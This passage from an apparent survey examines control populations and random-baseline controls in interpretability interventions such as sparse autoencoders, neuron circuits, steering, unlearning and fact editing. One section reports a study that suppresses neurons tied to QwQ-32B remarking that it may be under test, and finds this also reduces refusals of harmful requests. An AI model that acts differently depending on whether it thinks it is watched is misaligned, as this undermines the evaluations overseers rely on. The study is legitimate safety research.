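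Null features test a labelling rule one feature at a time. Korznikov and colleagues tested whole dictionaries by fixing some parts at random values, or keeping them close to those values, and training the rest as usual. They froze the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

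They compared these with fully trained dictionaries on several tests, including a causal editing test. To edit the statement "Paris is in France", they copied some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", using a trained filter to pick the right features. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

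The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72, a difference well within the variation between training runs. This seems to be a serious problem for using editing scores as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's real features.

The control is a sham dictionary, matched to the real one in size, training text and settings. It tests whether a good score requires freely learned directions. The sham still uses the trained language model, a trained encoder and a filter fitted to the task, so a high score for it doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs".

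Defenders of trained dictionaries can also reply that the soft-frozen directions are far from random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any given feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of c with its start can reach a cosine of up to √(1 − c²) with a feature at right angles to that start. The table lists this limit alongside their scores for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

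| Decoder directions | Highest cosine with such a feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 with the start | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.72 |

In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.60 is about 29 standard deviations above the average for random directions. In Luo and colleagues' steering experiment, directions with a cosine of about 0.49 to the real one had 85% of its effect, which suggests that a cosine of 0.60 could be enough to keep most of the effect. When the directions could not change at all, the editing score fell to 0.56, not much better than doing nothing. The version with a fixed encoder scored 0.64.

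The editing test could also show little difference between dictionaries at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, where even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats layer 12 as the informative comparison.

Trained dictionaries have a clearer advantage when single features are ablated. Noël found that, relative to the length of the vector removed, features from a trained dictionary had about 2.1 times the effect of features from an untrained random dictionary, but only 1.19 times the effect of features from a soft-frozen one. So most of the advantage seems to come from training the encoder. These figures measure the size of the effects, not their specificity.

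Dividing the effect by length can reverse the result. For the tenth of features that fired least often, the effect in a trained dictionary was 0.68 times that in a random one before the division and 1.69 times after it. Both differences were statistically significant. As with random steering vectors, a comparison with random features means little unless the researcher states what the two are matched on.

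Another control trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a language model that hasn't been trained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models get label scores similar to those from trained models. A good label score therefore can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Tests with known answers are better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. In an experiment that the survey describes, features from a model trained on chess games reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from an untrained model.

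Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test without random dictionaries, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features fired independently of one another, unlike real ones.

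The best direct answer to the random-dictionary result comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), which tested a narrower editing task. It used sentences in which GPT-2 has to name the person who receives something. Researchers could change only a few features at a time to alter one attribute of the sentence, such as a name. Dictionaries with fixed random decoders did much worse than ordinary ones when both were trained on these sentences, but about as well as ordinary dictionaries trained on general text, the usual training data.

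## Editing small sets of neurons and circuits

The features in the last section came from a second network, but neurons are part of the model itself. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, and a neuron is one of the thousands of numbers that the feed-forward block computes at each token. Like a feature, a neuron adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, in proportion to its value. Researchers edit a set of neurons by setting their values to zero, to an average, or to the values they take on another text (patching). They usually edit circuits with the same operations, but choose the components by tracing how they influence one another.

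*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This comparison shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not how many of them were necessary, whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect, or whether the group affects answers to other questions. Yavuz studied these points in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

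### A group that beats random neurons

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz measured the margin, the model's raw score (logit) for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers by the effect of setting them to zero, and drew 12 random neurons with the same number in each layer.

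| Change | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Chosen neurons set to zero | 27% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 0% |
| Chosen neurons given their values from other capital questions | 0% |

The chosen neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, and zeroing them lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The last row of the table gives no sign that they carry anything specific to the question, though the other results alone might have led a researcher to conclude that they store knowledge about capitals. Their values had a typical size of 2.53 and usually differed by only about 0.12 from their average on other questions. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, as zeroing an attention head can. Zeroing random neurons could not reveal this, because it only showed that most neurons matter less.

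### Several subsets with the same effect

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to find Simba before it can find Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". The table gives the median effect as a percentage of the original margin, so an effect above 100% flips the answer.

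| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the chosen neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Flipped answers with two separate subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect on the question used to choose the neurons | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Effect of the same neurons on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

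Flipping the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped it.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but arithmetic gives a reason to expect the pattern. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 2. If the margin is 3, any two of them flip the answer, so two separate pairs work. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends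 partly on how close the model already was to the other answer. Yavuz also looked for alternatives only among the 12 chosen neurons, so cases without separate subsets could still have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

The low-precision arithmetic in this study can give slightly different results for the same input in a different batch. To estimate this noise, Yavuz repeated the measurement for 30 subsets per question and took the largest discrepancy as the noise floor, which ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across the models. Two neurons counted as interacting only if their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than three times the noise floor or 5% of the whole group's effect, whichever was larger. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs qualified, but with a noise floor of 0.5 logits the test would miss any interaction below 1.5 logits. A subset that barely flips an answer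 might also fail to flip it on another run.

The control drew one random group per question. None of the 32 groups flipped an answer, so random groups probably flip answers less than about 10% of the time.

### Transfer to other questions

The chosen groups transferred well to rephrased questions. The subsets with the largest effects on the original wording also had the largest effects on the new wording, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The groups' effect on other two-step questions was much smaller (last row of the table), so they seem far more specific than the groups in the first study.

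Part of the effect still came from general disruption. When Yavuz patched the chosen neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin fell by 85% to 92%, about half as much as with the matching values. These estimates are very uncertain (the interval for Qwen is 2% to 140%), but they suggest that wrong values can cause much of the drop without steering the model towards Simba.

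### Drawing random neurons layer by layer

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, used much larger sets. Reasoning models sometimes write, while working on a request, that someone may be testing them. The researchers ranked the 1.77 million neurons of QwQ-32B by how differently they behaved in such sentences and in the rest of the model's reasoning. They then changed the activity of between 1,000 and 30,000 of the highest-ranked neurons. They drew the random neurons for comparison as follows:

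1. Count the targeted neurons in each layer.
2. Exclude the 50,000 highest-ranked neurons in the whole model.
3. From the remaining neurons, draw the same number in each layer, without drawing any neuron twice.

Counting by layer rules out the neurons' depth as an explanation for the result. Of the top 1,000 neurons, 58% were in layers 32 to 52, which make up a third of the model, so an ordinary random draw would have put far fewer there. Drawing equal numbers ensures that the targeted set doesn't have a greater effect simply because it has more neurons. The exclusion keeps the targeted neurons out of the control, where they would produce some of the target effect and make the real intervention look less specific. It also removes at least 20,000 neurons that narrowly missed selection.

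However, the exclusion makes the control easier to beat. It removes every neuron with a fairly strong link to the behaviour, so the comparison can't show whether a lower-ranked set would have worked nearly as well. The procedure also doesn't ensure that the two sets disturb the model equally.

Across the models and tests in the main experiments, remarks about being tested appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses. Changing 5,000 targeted neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%, while changing random neurons had little effect. Feng and colleagues measured the effect on refusal using harmful requests for which QwQ-32B made no such remark either before or after the targeted change, so removing the remarks couldn't explain a change in refusal. The model refused 56.5% of these requests before any intervention.

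| Neurons changed | Change in refusal, targeted (points) | Change in refusal, random (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5,000 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| 10,000 | −5.5 | −1.4 |
| 20,000 | −9.3 | +0.4 |
| 30,000 | −10.1 | −2.0 |

When the targeted set contained 10,000 or more neurons, the intervention clearly affected refusal as well as the remarks, so the set is not specific to one behaviour. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output along the model's refusal direction. This recovered about half of the lost refusals, and the remarks stayed rare. Tests of science, mathematics and instruction following showed no large decline, but with 100 questions per test and two runs, they could easily have missed a small one.

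Changing large random sets of neurons can also affect the model. It weakened an internal signal associated with being tested, measured before the model had written anything. Changing 1,000 random neurons reduced this signal about a fifth as much as changing the targeted ones, and changing 30,000 random neurons reduced it 54% as much.

### Side effects of steering eight heads

Using fewer components doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered up to eight attention heads at a time and compared three ways of choosing them, with eight runs of each. Zhang measured off-target change on 32 MMLU questions. An intervention passed this test if the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after it was at most 0.001. The test was one part of a six-part protocol that a later section covers.

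| Behaviour steered | Average KL divergence | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to humanities questions | 0.110 to 0.497 | 0 of 24 |
| Answers to science and mathematics questions | 0.119 to 0.582 | 0 of 24 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0 of 24 |
| Refusal | 0.001 for the best method | 4 of 24 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about collateral damage because the control population was very close to the target population. Those interventions were meant to change answers to MMLU questions, and Zhang computed the steering directions for each control question from a version of that question with two options swapped.

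MMLU is a more suitable control for sentiment. All 24 runs failed, but the threshold is strict. Siu and colleagues' filter for side effects allowed a KL divergence of 0.1, about ten times the largest value for sentiment. The refusal interventions did best on this control, but none came close enough to its target to meet Zhang's criterion for success, and an intervention that barely works can easily leave other behaviour unchanged.

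Zhang also tested transfer to new multiple-choice questions, using components larger than single heads. The chosen components produced about 99% of the requested change when Zhang refitted the steering strengths to those questions, but about 2% when Zhang froze the whole intervention. The refitting used the desired results for the new questions, so the 99% shows that the components can be reused, but not that the original edit transfers.

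### Rejecting states that any disturbance would move

A random control usually gives one result for an intervention, averaged over many inputs. *Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) instead runs the control separately for each answer. Reasoning models often continue after stating an answer, and the method tries to detect when they could stop. It temporarily zeroes 256 neurons in Qwen3-8B that help keep the reasoning going and measures how much this shifts the model towards stopping. As a control, it also zeroes two random sets of neurons, matched by layer and number. It then discards these altered computations and either returns the answer or lets the unaltered model continue.

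The decision uses two quantities:

```
specific response = stop score (targeted) − higher stop score (random)

random shift = largest change in stop score from either random set
```

The method accepts an early stop if the specific response is at least 6 and the random shift is at most 0.75. The second condition is the random null cap. Two invented cases show why it is useful:

| State | Unaltered score | Targeted | Random sets | Specific response | Random shift | Decision |
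|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −5 | 4 | −4.6 and −5.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | Stop |
| Fragile | −5 | 4 | −2.0 and −5.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Continue |

Both cases meet the first condition. In the fragile case, a random edit also changes the score a lot, so the response to the targeted edit may only reflect how sensitive the model is at that moment.

On 512 attempts at held-out mathematics problems, the method accepted 86 early stops after this test. All had correct answers, and stopping early reduced reasoning computation by 2.6%. A cap that suits one model can be too loose for another. On Qwen3-1.7B, three of the stops accepted in one evaluation cut off reasoning that would have reached the right answer. Their random shifts were between 0.47 and 0.56, well under the cap. Qi and Jiang lowered the cap to 0.4375 for that model, and all 54 stops accepted in a new evaluation on 256 problems were correct.

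The cap tests whether the response is specific, not whether the answer is right. On general-knowledge questions, 71 of 190 accepted stops returned a wrong answer, although most of those answers would have stayed wrong with more reasoning. The specific response had an AUROC of 0.502 for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

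Qi and Jiang first tried permanent edits. One saved 173 tokens per problem in an early test but only 18 in a larger one, with a confidence interval that included zero. It did no better than a random edit. A set of neurons that is dispensable just after an answer may be needed later.

### A fact editor built on circuits

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits facts through circuits of features. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate a feed-forward block. For each edit, SCAN traces which features lead to the old answer, keeps the most influential, and changes what they add to the model's activations. It also traces the features for each new question and applies an edit only if they overlap enough with the edited ones.

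These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits from CounterFact. The last column is the locality score, here the percentage of control questions whose answers did not change.

| Method | Edited facts | Rewordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 |
| GRACE | 100 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

SCAN's locality on CounterFact was also above 90% on the other two main models. SCAN's scores on six tests of general ability did not drop much through 3,000 edits, while those of MEMIT and another method, RECT, fell towards zero after 2,000.

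The overlap check probably explains much of this. An edit that stays switched off for a question can't damage the answer, whatever features it would have changed. GRACE also switches its edits on selectively, and it preserves unrelated facts even better, but its edits almost never apply to rewordings. A researcher could test how much the circuit itself contributes by keeping SCAN's overlap check but editing random features instead of the circuit's.

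The full circuits did not reliably indicate which fact a question was about. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for an edited fact had a 26% overlap with the circuit for a rewording, but a 30% overlap with the circuit for a neighbouring fact, where overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number found in at least one of the two circuits. For example, questions about the native languages of two Dutch speakers both activated features that seem to represent languages in general. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only features that are active at the last token of the subject's name. This raised the overlap to 59% for rewordings and lowered it to 16% for neighbouring facts.

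That choice suits CounterFact, whose control questions are about other subjects. A question about the same person but a different fact would probably share many of the remaining features and could activate the edit. RippleEdits includes such questions, so it would be a harder test.

### Neurons that predict hallucination but don't control it

SCAN and the other methods choose components at least partly by their influence on the output or by their activity during a behaviour. Neurons that predict a behaviour may not control it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do for wrong answers to medical questions, using four models and four datasets. A simple classifier applied to the models' neurons predicted these hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

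Information about hallucination was spread widely across neurons. Selected neurons predicted hallucination better than random ones only when the sets were small, mostly fewer than 50 neurons. For every model, 500 random neurons from the same layer gave an AUROC within 0.01 of the best result.

Changing the selected neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on the study's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make correct answers reliably more or less likely. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering did not differ significantly from the control conditions in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

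Some of those comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could have missed a real effect. Targeted steering also showed no advantage on the datasets where the models hallucinated more often, which give better evidence. But the experiment had no positive control, only random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero. The lack of an advantage could therefore mean either that the neurons don't control hallucination or that this method of steering, applied at a single layer, couldn't change it.

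## How often studies check what should not change

Many of the studies described so far set out to test controls or side effects, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. A few researchers have counted what other papers do, but only one of these counts, which covers steering, records whether papers checked behaviour that should stay the same.

### Twelve steering methods and benchmarks

Goyal and Daumé compiled this count as background to their experiment on refusal. They listed 12 steering methods and benchmarks from 2023 to 2025 and marked which of their three levels of specificity each one had tested.

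| Check | Number out of 12 |
|---|---|
| General specificity: fluency | 5 |
| General specificity: accuracy on standard tests | 3 |
| Control specificity: a closely related behaviour | 2 |
| Robust specificity: that behaviour under shifted conditions | 0 |
| None of these | 3 |

Eight of the 12 checked fluency or general ability, two checked a closely related behaviour, and none checked that behaviour under shifted conditions. The rows add up to 13 because one method, representation engineering, passed two kinds of check. Its developers tested whether making a model refuse more harmful requests also changed its answers to harmless ones. Several of the 12 had tested whether the intended effect carried over to new kinds of input, but not whether the related behaviour was preserved on those inputs.

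The figure of eight counts fluency as a control. It falls to three if only accuracy on standard tests counts. Combining fluency with other ratings in a single score can also hide damage. AxBench, one of the 12, takes the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the steered concept, relevance to the request and fluency. Yang and colleagues use the same formula. If two of the ratings are 2, a reply gets 1.5 overall whether it scores 1 for the concept or 1 for relevance, so weak steering and collateral damage can produce the same overall score.

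Goyal and Daumé give no rule for choosing the 12 papers and don't say who coded them. They used the table to argue for their own experiment, so their selection may favour papers that show the gap. The table has no column for control interventions. Luo and colleagues call a comparison with random directions of equal length the standard evidence in steering, but they don't count how many papers include one.

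The table is also somewhat out of date. Since it was made, Ong and colleagues have measured 66 other behaviours for each one they steered. Yang and colleagues describe a newer benchmark, FaithSteer-BENCH, that tests general ability and robustness to changed conditions, but uses only one steering strength and doesn't measure fluency or safety. Yang and colleagues' own suite includes a control intervention, a direction computed after randomly dividing the training examples. It is unclear how many steering papers have adopted any of these checks.

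### Audits of other questions

Three more papers audited research on the internal workings of models, but none counted control populations. Noël looked at how papers report the effects of ablating features. Lin and Liu (*Position*, 2026) looked for stated causal assumptions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) compared the wording of claims with the strength of the methods behind them.

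| Audit | Sample | Coders | Text they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noël | 5 papers that fitted a narrow definition; 4 others excluded | AI agents, with checks by the author | Methods sections |
| Lin and Liu, first audit | 10 papers, chosen to cover four methods | One person | Abstracts and main texts |
| Lin and Liu, second audit | 30 papers, chosen in a similar way | Two people | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
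| Joshi and colleagues | 186 claims in 50 papers, chosen to cover the main methods | A language model with human oversight | Full texts |

Noël audited five papers, recording whether each reported the token at which it measured a feature's effect, a choice that can change the result, and whether it divided the effect by the size of the change to the activations. Noël concludes that none of the five reports the token, although the audit's own table lists "one curated token" for one of them. Noël expects that some authors took these precautions without reporting them. Neither item in the audit shows whether a paper tested anything besides the target.

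Lin and Liu point out that an ablation shows only that the model's behaviour changed. To conclude that the component is the mechanism, a researcher must also assume, for example, that the intervention didn't activate a parallel circuit. None of the first ten papers had a section listing such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have disproved the causal claim, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis.

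None of the 30 papers in the second audit had such a section either, but this adds little. The coders saw only abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers, which corresponds to a κ of 0.26, where

```
κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
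```

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The number of papers that treated a good test score as if it established a causal claim was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. They describe the first sample as too small and selective to estimate how common the problem is.

A negative control is one way to test a causal assumption, but a paper can test several control populations without a section on assumptions, or list its assumptions carefully and test only the target.

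Joshi and colleagues rated each claim's method and wording separately on a three-step scale. The lowest step is a correlation, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For 99 of the 185 claims they could rate (53.5%), the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure drops to 47% without the claims that scored as too strong only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

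The choice of coder mattered more than that. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and seven language models then repeated it with a fixed prompt. Their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus gave 42% when it repeated the coding. Checking 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections to 16% of them. Joshi and colleagues have not published the list of papers, and they warn against taking the result as evidence that those papers' findings are unreliable.

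Their scale also takes almost no account of controls. Suppose a researcher ablates five heads, tests one task and writes that "ablating these heads lowers accuracy". This claim passes because its wording matches the method. If a second researcher also ablates random heads and tests three control tasks, but calls the original five heads "the circuit", that claim counts as too strong.

### Unlearning and fact editing

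No one seems to have published a count of how many unlearning or fact-editing studies use control populations or control interventions, though surveys describe the practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that researchers commonly test models on the retain set, MMLU and three similar tests of general ability. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reviews benchmarks, metrics and datasets. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, warns that the benchmarks' tests of general usefulness may not match those that companies run before releasing a model. For fact editing, Liu and colleagues describe the usual locality scores but don't say how many papers report them. Chew and colleagues' review of eight benchmarks for models that handle images and text comes closest to a count, but it covers benchmarks rather than the studies that use them.

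The number of studies that use a benchmark with negative controls doesn't show how many report those controls, because researchers may report only some of the benchmark's scores. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), for example, openly reports only some of the metrics from two unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. Its TOFU results include all three control populations, but another paper might leave some out.

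Searching papers for keywords would also give wrong answers. *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" to mean the share of edited facts that the model now gets right, which most papers on fact editing call efficacy. A search for "specificity" would wrongly count this measure of success as a control.

### Controls that come with a benchmark

Without counts, one can still compare what the common benchmarks include. Unlearning has the most varied set. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses TOFU's forget set and three control populations, along with MUSE, which tests retained knowledge and tracks results as the forget set grows or deletion requests accumulate. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, has two retain sets and seven tests of general ability.

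Research on components has fewer tests available for what should not change. RAVEL, the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used on sparse autoencoders, checks whether other facts about the same subject stay the same. For circuits, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes held-out data and comparisons with null baselines. None of its seven items includes checking whether the model still performs other tasks, although the paper says the list isn't exhaustive.

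The second column of this table comes from the design of the benchmarks. The last two columns are judgements based on the studies in earlier sections.

| Intervention | Built into common benchmarks | Left to the researcher | Apparently rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact editing | Unrelated facts (zsRE); other subjects with the same answer (CounterFact) | Other facts about the same subject; general ability | Random edits of the same size |
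| Unlearning | Retain set, real authors and world facts (TOFU); general ability (WMDP) | New questions close to the forget set | Unlearning unrelated text as a sham |
| Activation steering | Fluency and relevance (AxBench); other safety-related behaviours (SteeringSafety) | General ability; random directions of equal length | Related behaviours under adversarial prompts; random directions matched by disturbance |
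| Ablation | Other facts about the same subject, for features (RAVEL); nothing standard for attention heads | Random components; a second task | Both of these together; positive controls |
| Circuit editing | Whatever a borrowed dataset contains, such as CounterFact's neighbours | Random neurons, matched by layer | Random components edited in the same way as the circuit |

These differences probably arise partly because facts have a regular structure, so a program can generate thousands of near controls by keeping the relation and changing the subject. A behaviour such as politeness has no obvious list of similar behaviours to use as controls, so someone has to choose them by hand.

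Whether a study checks for damage elsewhere in the model may also depend on the purpose of the intervention. People who edit a fact or make a model unlearn a book want to keep using the model, so such damage is a problem for them. Someone who ablates an attention head usually wants to explain one task and restores the head afterwards, so damage to other tasks does no practical harm and there is less reason to look for it.

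Control interventions follow nearly the opposite pattern, perhaps because some take much more work than others. A random steering vector takes a line of code, and Huang's random sets of heads needed almost no extra computing. A sham intervention for unlearning requires choosing other text and repeating the training. The common benchmarks for editing and unlearning also have no score for a sham, so researchers can report every benchmark score without running one.

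### What a sound count would need

A sound count would start with a defined set of papers, such as every paper at certain conferences in certain years that changes a network's weights or activations and claims a targeted effect. The researchers would then draw papers at random from each of the five kinds of intervention. The sample would have to be fairly large. Even if Goyal and Daumé had drawn their 12 papers at random, finding no checks of robust specificity would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. If none of 100 randomly drawn papers had such a check, the limit would be about 3%.

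The coders would need full texts, including appendices, because the name of a control doesn't always show what the researchers did with it. In the registered plan for *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), one check required steering to change the behaviour by at least 25 percentage points and to beat random directions of equal length. When the researchers audited their own work, they found that the check had tested only the first requirement. They had compared steering with random directions at another stage, and the error changed none of their results. But someone coding from the plan would have recorded a control that the researchers never applied as described.

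Two people should code every paper independently and report their agreement for each code, because overall agreement looks high when a control is rare. If two coders each find a near control in five of 100 papers, but only two of those papers are the same, they still agree on 94 papers, while κ is only 0.37. Language models could help find the relevant passages, but the spread of results in Joshi and colleagues' study suggests that they shouldn't be the only coders.

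Near controls, distant controls and control interventions need separate codes. Goyal and Daumé's refusal experiment has near and distant controls but no control intervention. Huang's experiment on GPT-2 has a control intervention and a distant control (arithmetic) but no near control. A single code for "tested specificity" would not distinguish the two experiments.

It would also help to record whether each control fits the claim. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this in a neighbouring field, for models that make predictions from tables using the meaning of column names or other documentation. Researchers often shuffle the names to test whether such information helps. In one dataset that the paper reanalysed, shuffling lowered the model's AUROC by 0.066, but replacing the names with meaningless labels raised it by 0.003. The drop came from giving the model misleading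 names, since the correct ones had given it no measurable help.

Sheem and colleagues then examined 25 such comparisons in nine studies. Eighteen came with an explicit claim that the knowledge improved prediction. They checked whether the control removed that knowledge, preserved all other information, and left the model and training unchanged. Only one of the 18 clearly met all three conditions, and 11 failed at least one. The other six were described too vaguely to judge, so a count of controls for network interventions would also need an "unclear" category.

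## Proposed standards for control sets

Researchers could more easily judge whether a control fits a claim if they agreed on what makes a good control. Several proposals from 2026 are relevant, though most are about broader topics, such as causal claims in general, and cover controls only in part.

### What the proposals require

Zhang's protocol for steering has six parts:

1. Reachability: how close the steered output comes to the requested one.
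2. Signed reversal: whether the opposite change moves the behaviour back.
3. Dose response: how the behaviour changes with the strength of steering.
4. Feedback controllability: whether adjusting the strength alone can reach a series of chosen targets.
5. Off-target preservation: how little the model's predictions change on unrelated prompts.
6. Held-out reuse: whether the intervention works on new prompts.

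Only the fifth is a negative control. The other five describe how well a researcher can control the target, and doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. In the refusal experiments, the score rose with every increase in strength on all 48 dose curves, yet none of the interventions passed the reversal test. Passing also depends on whether the threshold applies to the average or to every prompt. Four refusal runs had an average KL divergence below the threshold, but only two of them stayed below it on every prompt.

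*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a disclosure rule. An interpretability paper's abstract must state whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section must list the assumptions behind the claim and the evidence for each. For every core assumption, the paper must include a test that could disprove it, an analysis of what follows if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. The paper must also discuss how its conclusions would change if key assumptions failed. A control population would be a good test of the assumption that a component serves only one task, but a paper could comply without running any control, because stating what finding would count against the assumption also satisfies the rule.

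*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines that anyone can challenge. Its sample guidelines include repeating an analysis on random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights and checking that the result gets worse.

Noël recommends that papers that ablate features from sparse autoencoders should report which tokens they measured and how many per feature, divide each effect by the size of the change to the activations, leave out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text, and give the range of results across dictionaries trained in different ways. Leaving out special tokens matters because including the first position changed one released dictionary's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

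### Specificity and confounds in Mechanistic Validity

The most detailed criteria come from Mechanistic Validity, a website about how to evaluate claims that a component performs a particular computation. Its main pages list no author or institution, so readers can judge the criteria only by their reasoning.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3 — Specificity* accepts two kinds of test. The first applies the same ablation at the same strength and measures performance on an unrelated task, which should drop substantially less than performance on the target task. The second swaps part of the model's activations between sentences and checks what information is transferred. For example, the swap might reliably transfer whether the subject is singular or plural (a score of 0.48) but hardly ever whether the object is (0.04). Researchers who ran no control must report specificity as "unsatisfied".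 This may be the most useful rule on the site, because it lets readers see that a control is missing.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control* is meant to distinguish damage caused by losing a component's own computation from damage caused by disturbing the components that receive its output. Researchers should replace the component's activity with zero, with its average and with its value on another input. Similar damage from all three supports the claim, and trying only one method earns a partial pass. Much more damage from the average than from zero counts as a sign of a confound. The criterion has no rule for the opposite pattern, which seems more likely because zero was the more disruptive value for typical components in GPT-2.

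Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the criteria to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2, found by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, that names the person who receives something. It marks specificity as "not tested". Only one of the twelve combinations in its grid of three circuits and four tasks has a result. The case study also appears to make an error by giving 87% as the share of the original score that the circuit recovers on its own, then reusing the figure as the drop in the score when the circuit is removed. The second figure comes from a different experiment and can't be inferred from the first.

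### The dose curve

The site Mechanistic Validity proposes testing at least five strengths of an intervention and plotting the target and a control population on the same axes. Researchers then look for the threshold where the target starts to change, the plateau where it stops improving, and the onset of damage to the control. The intervention is specific at strengths between the threshold and the onset. The site calls this range the therapeutic window, by analogy with a drug that may work at one dose and cause side effects at a higher one.

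The site gives an invented example in which a researcher adds a direction that should help a model make verbs agree with their subjects:

| Strength | Agreement accuracy (%) | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1 | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 68.1 | 41.2 |

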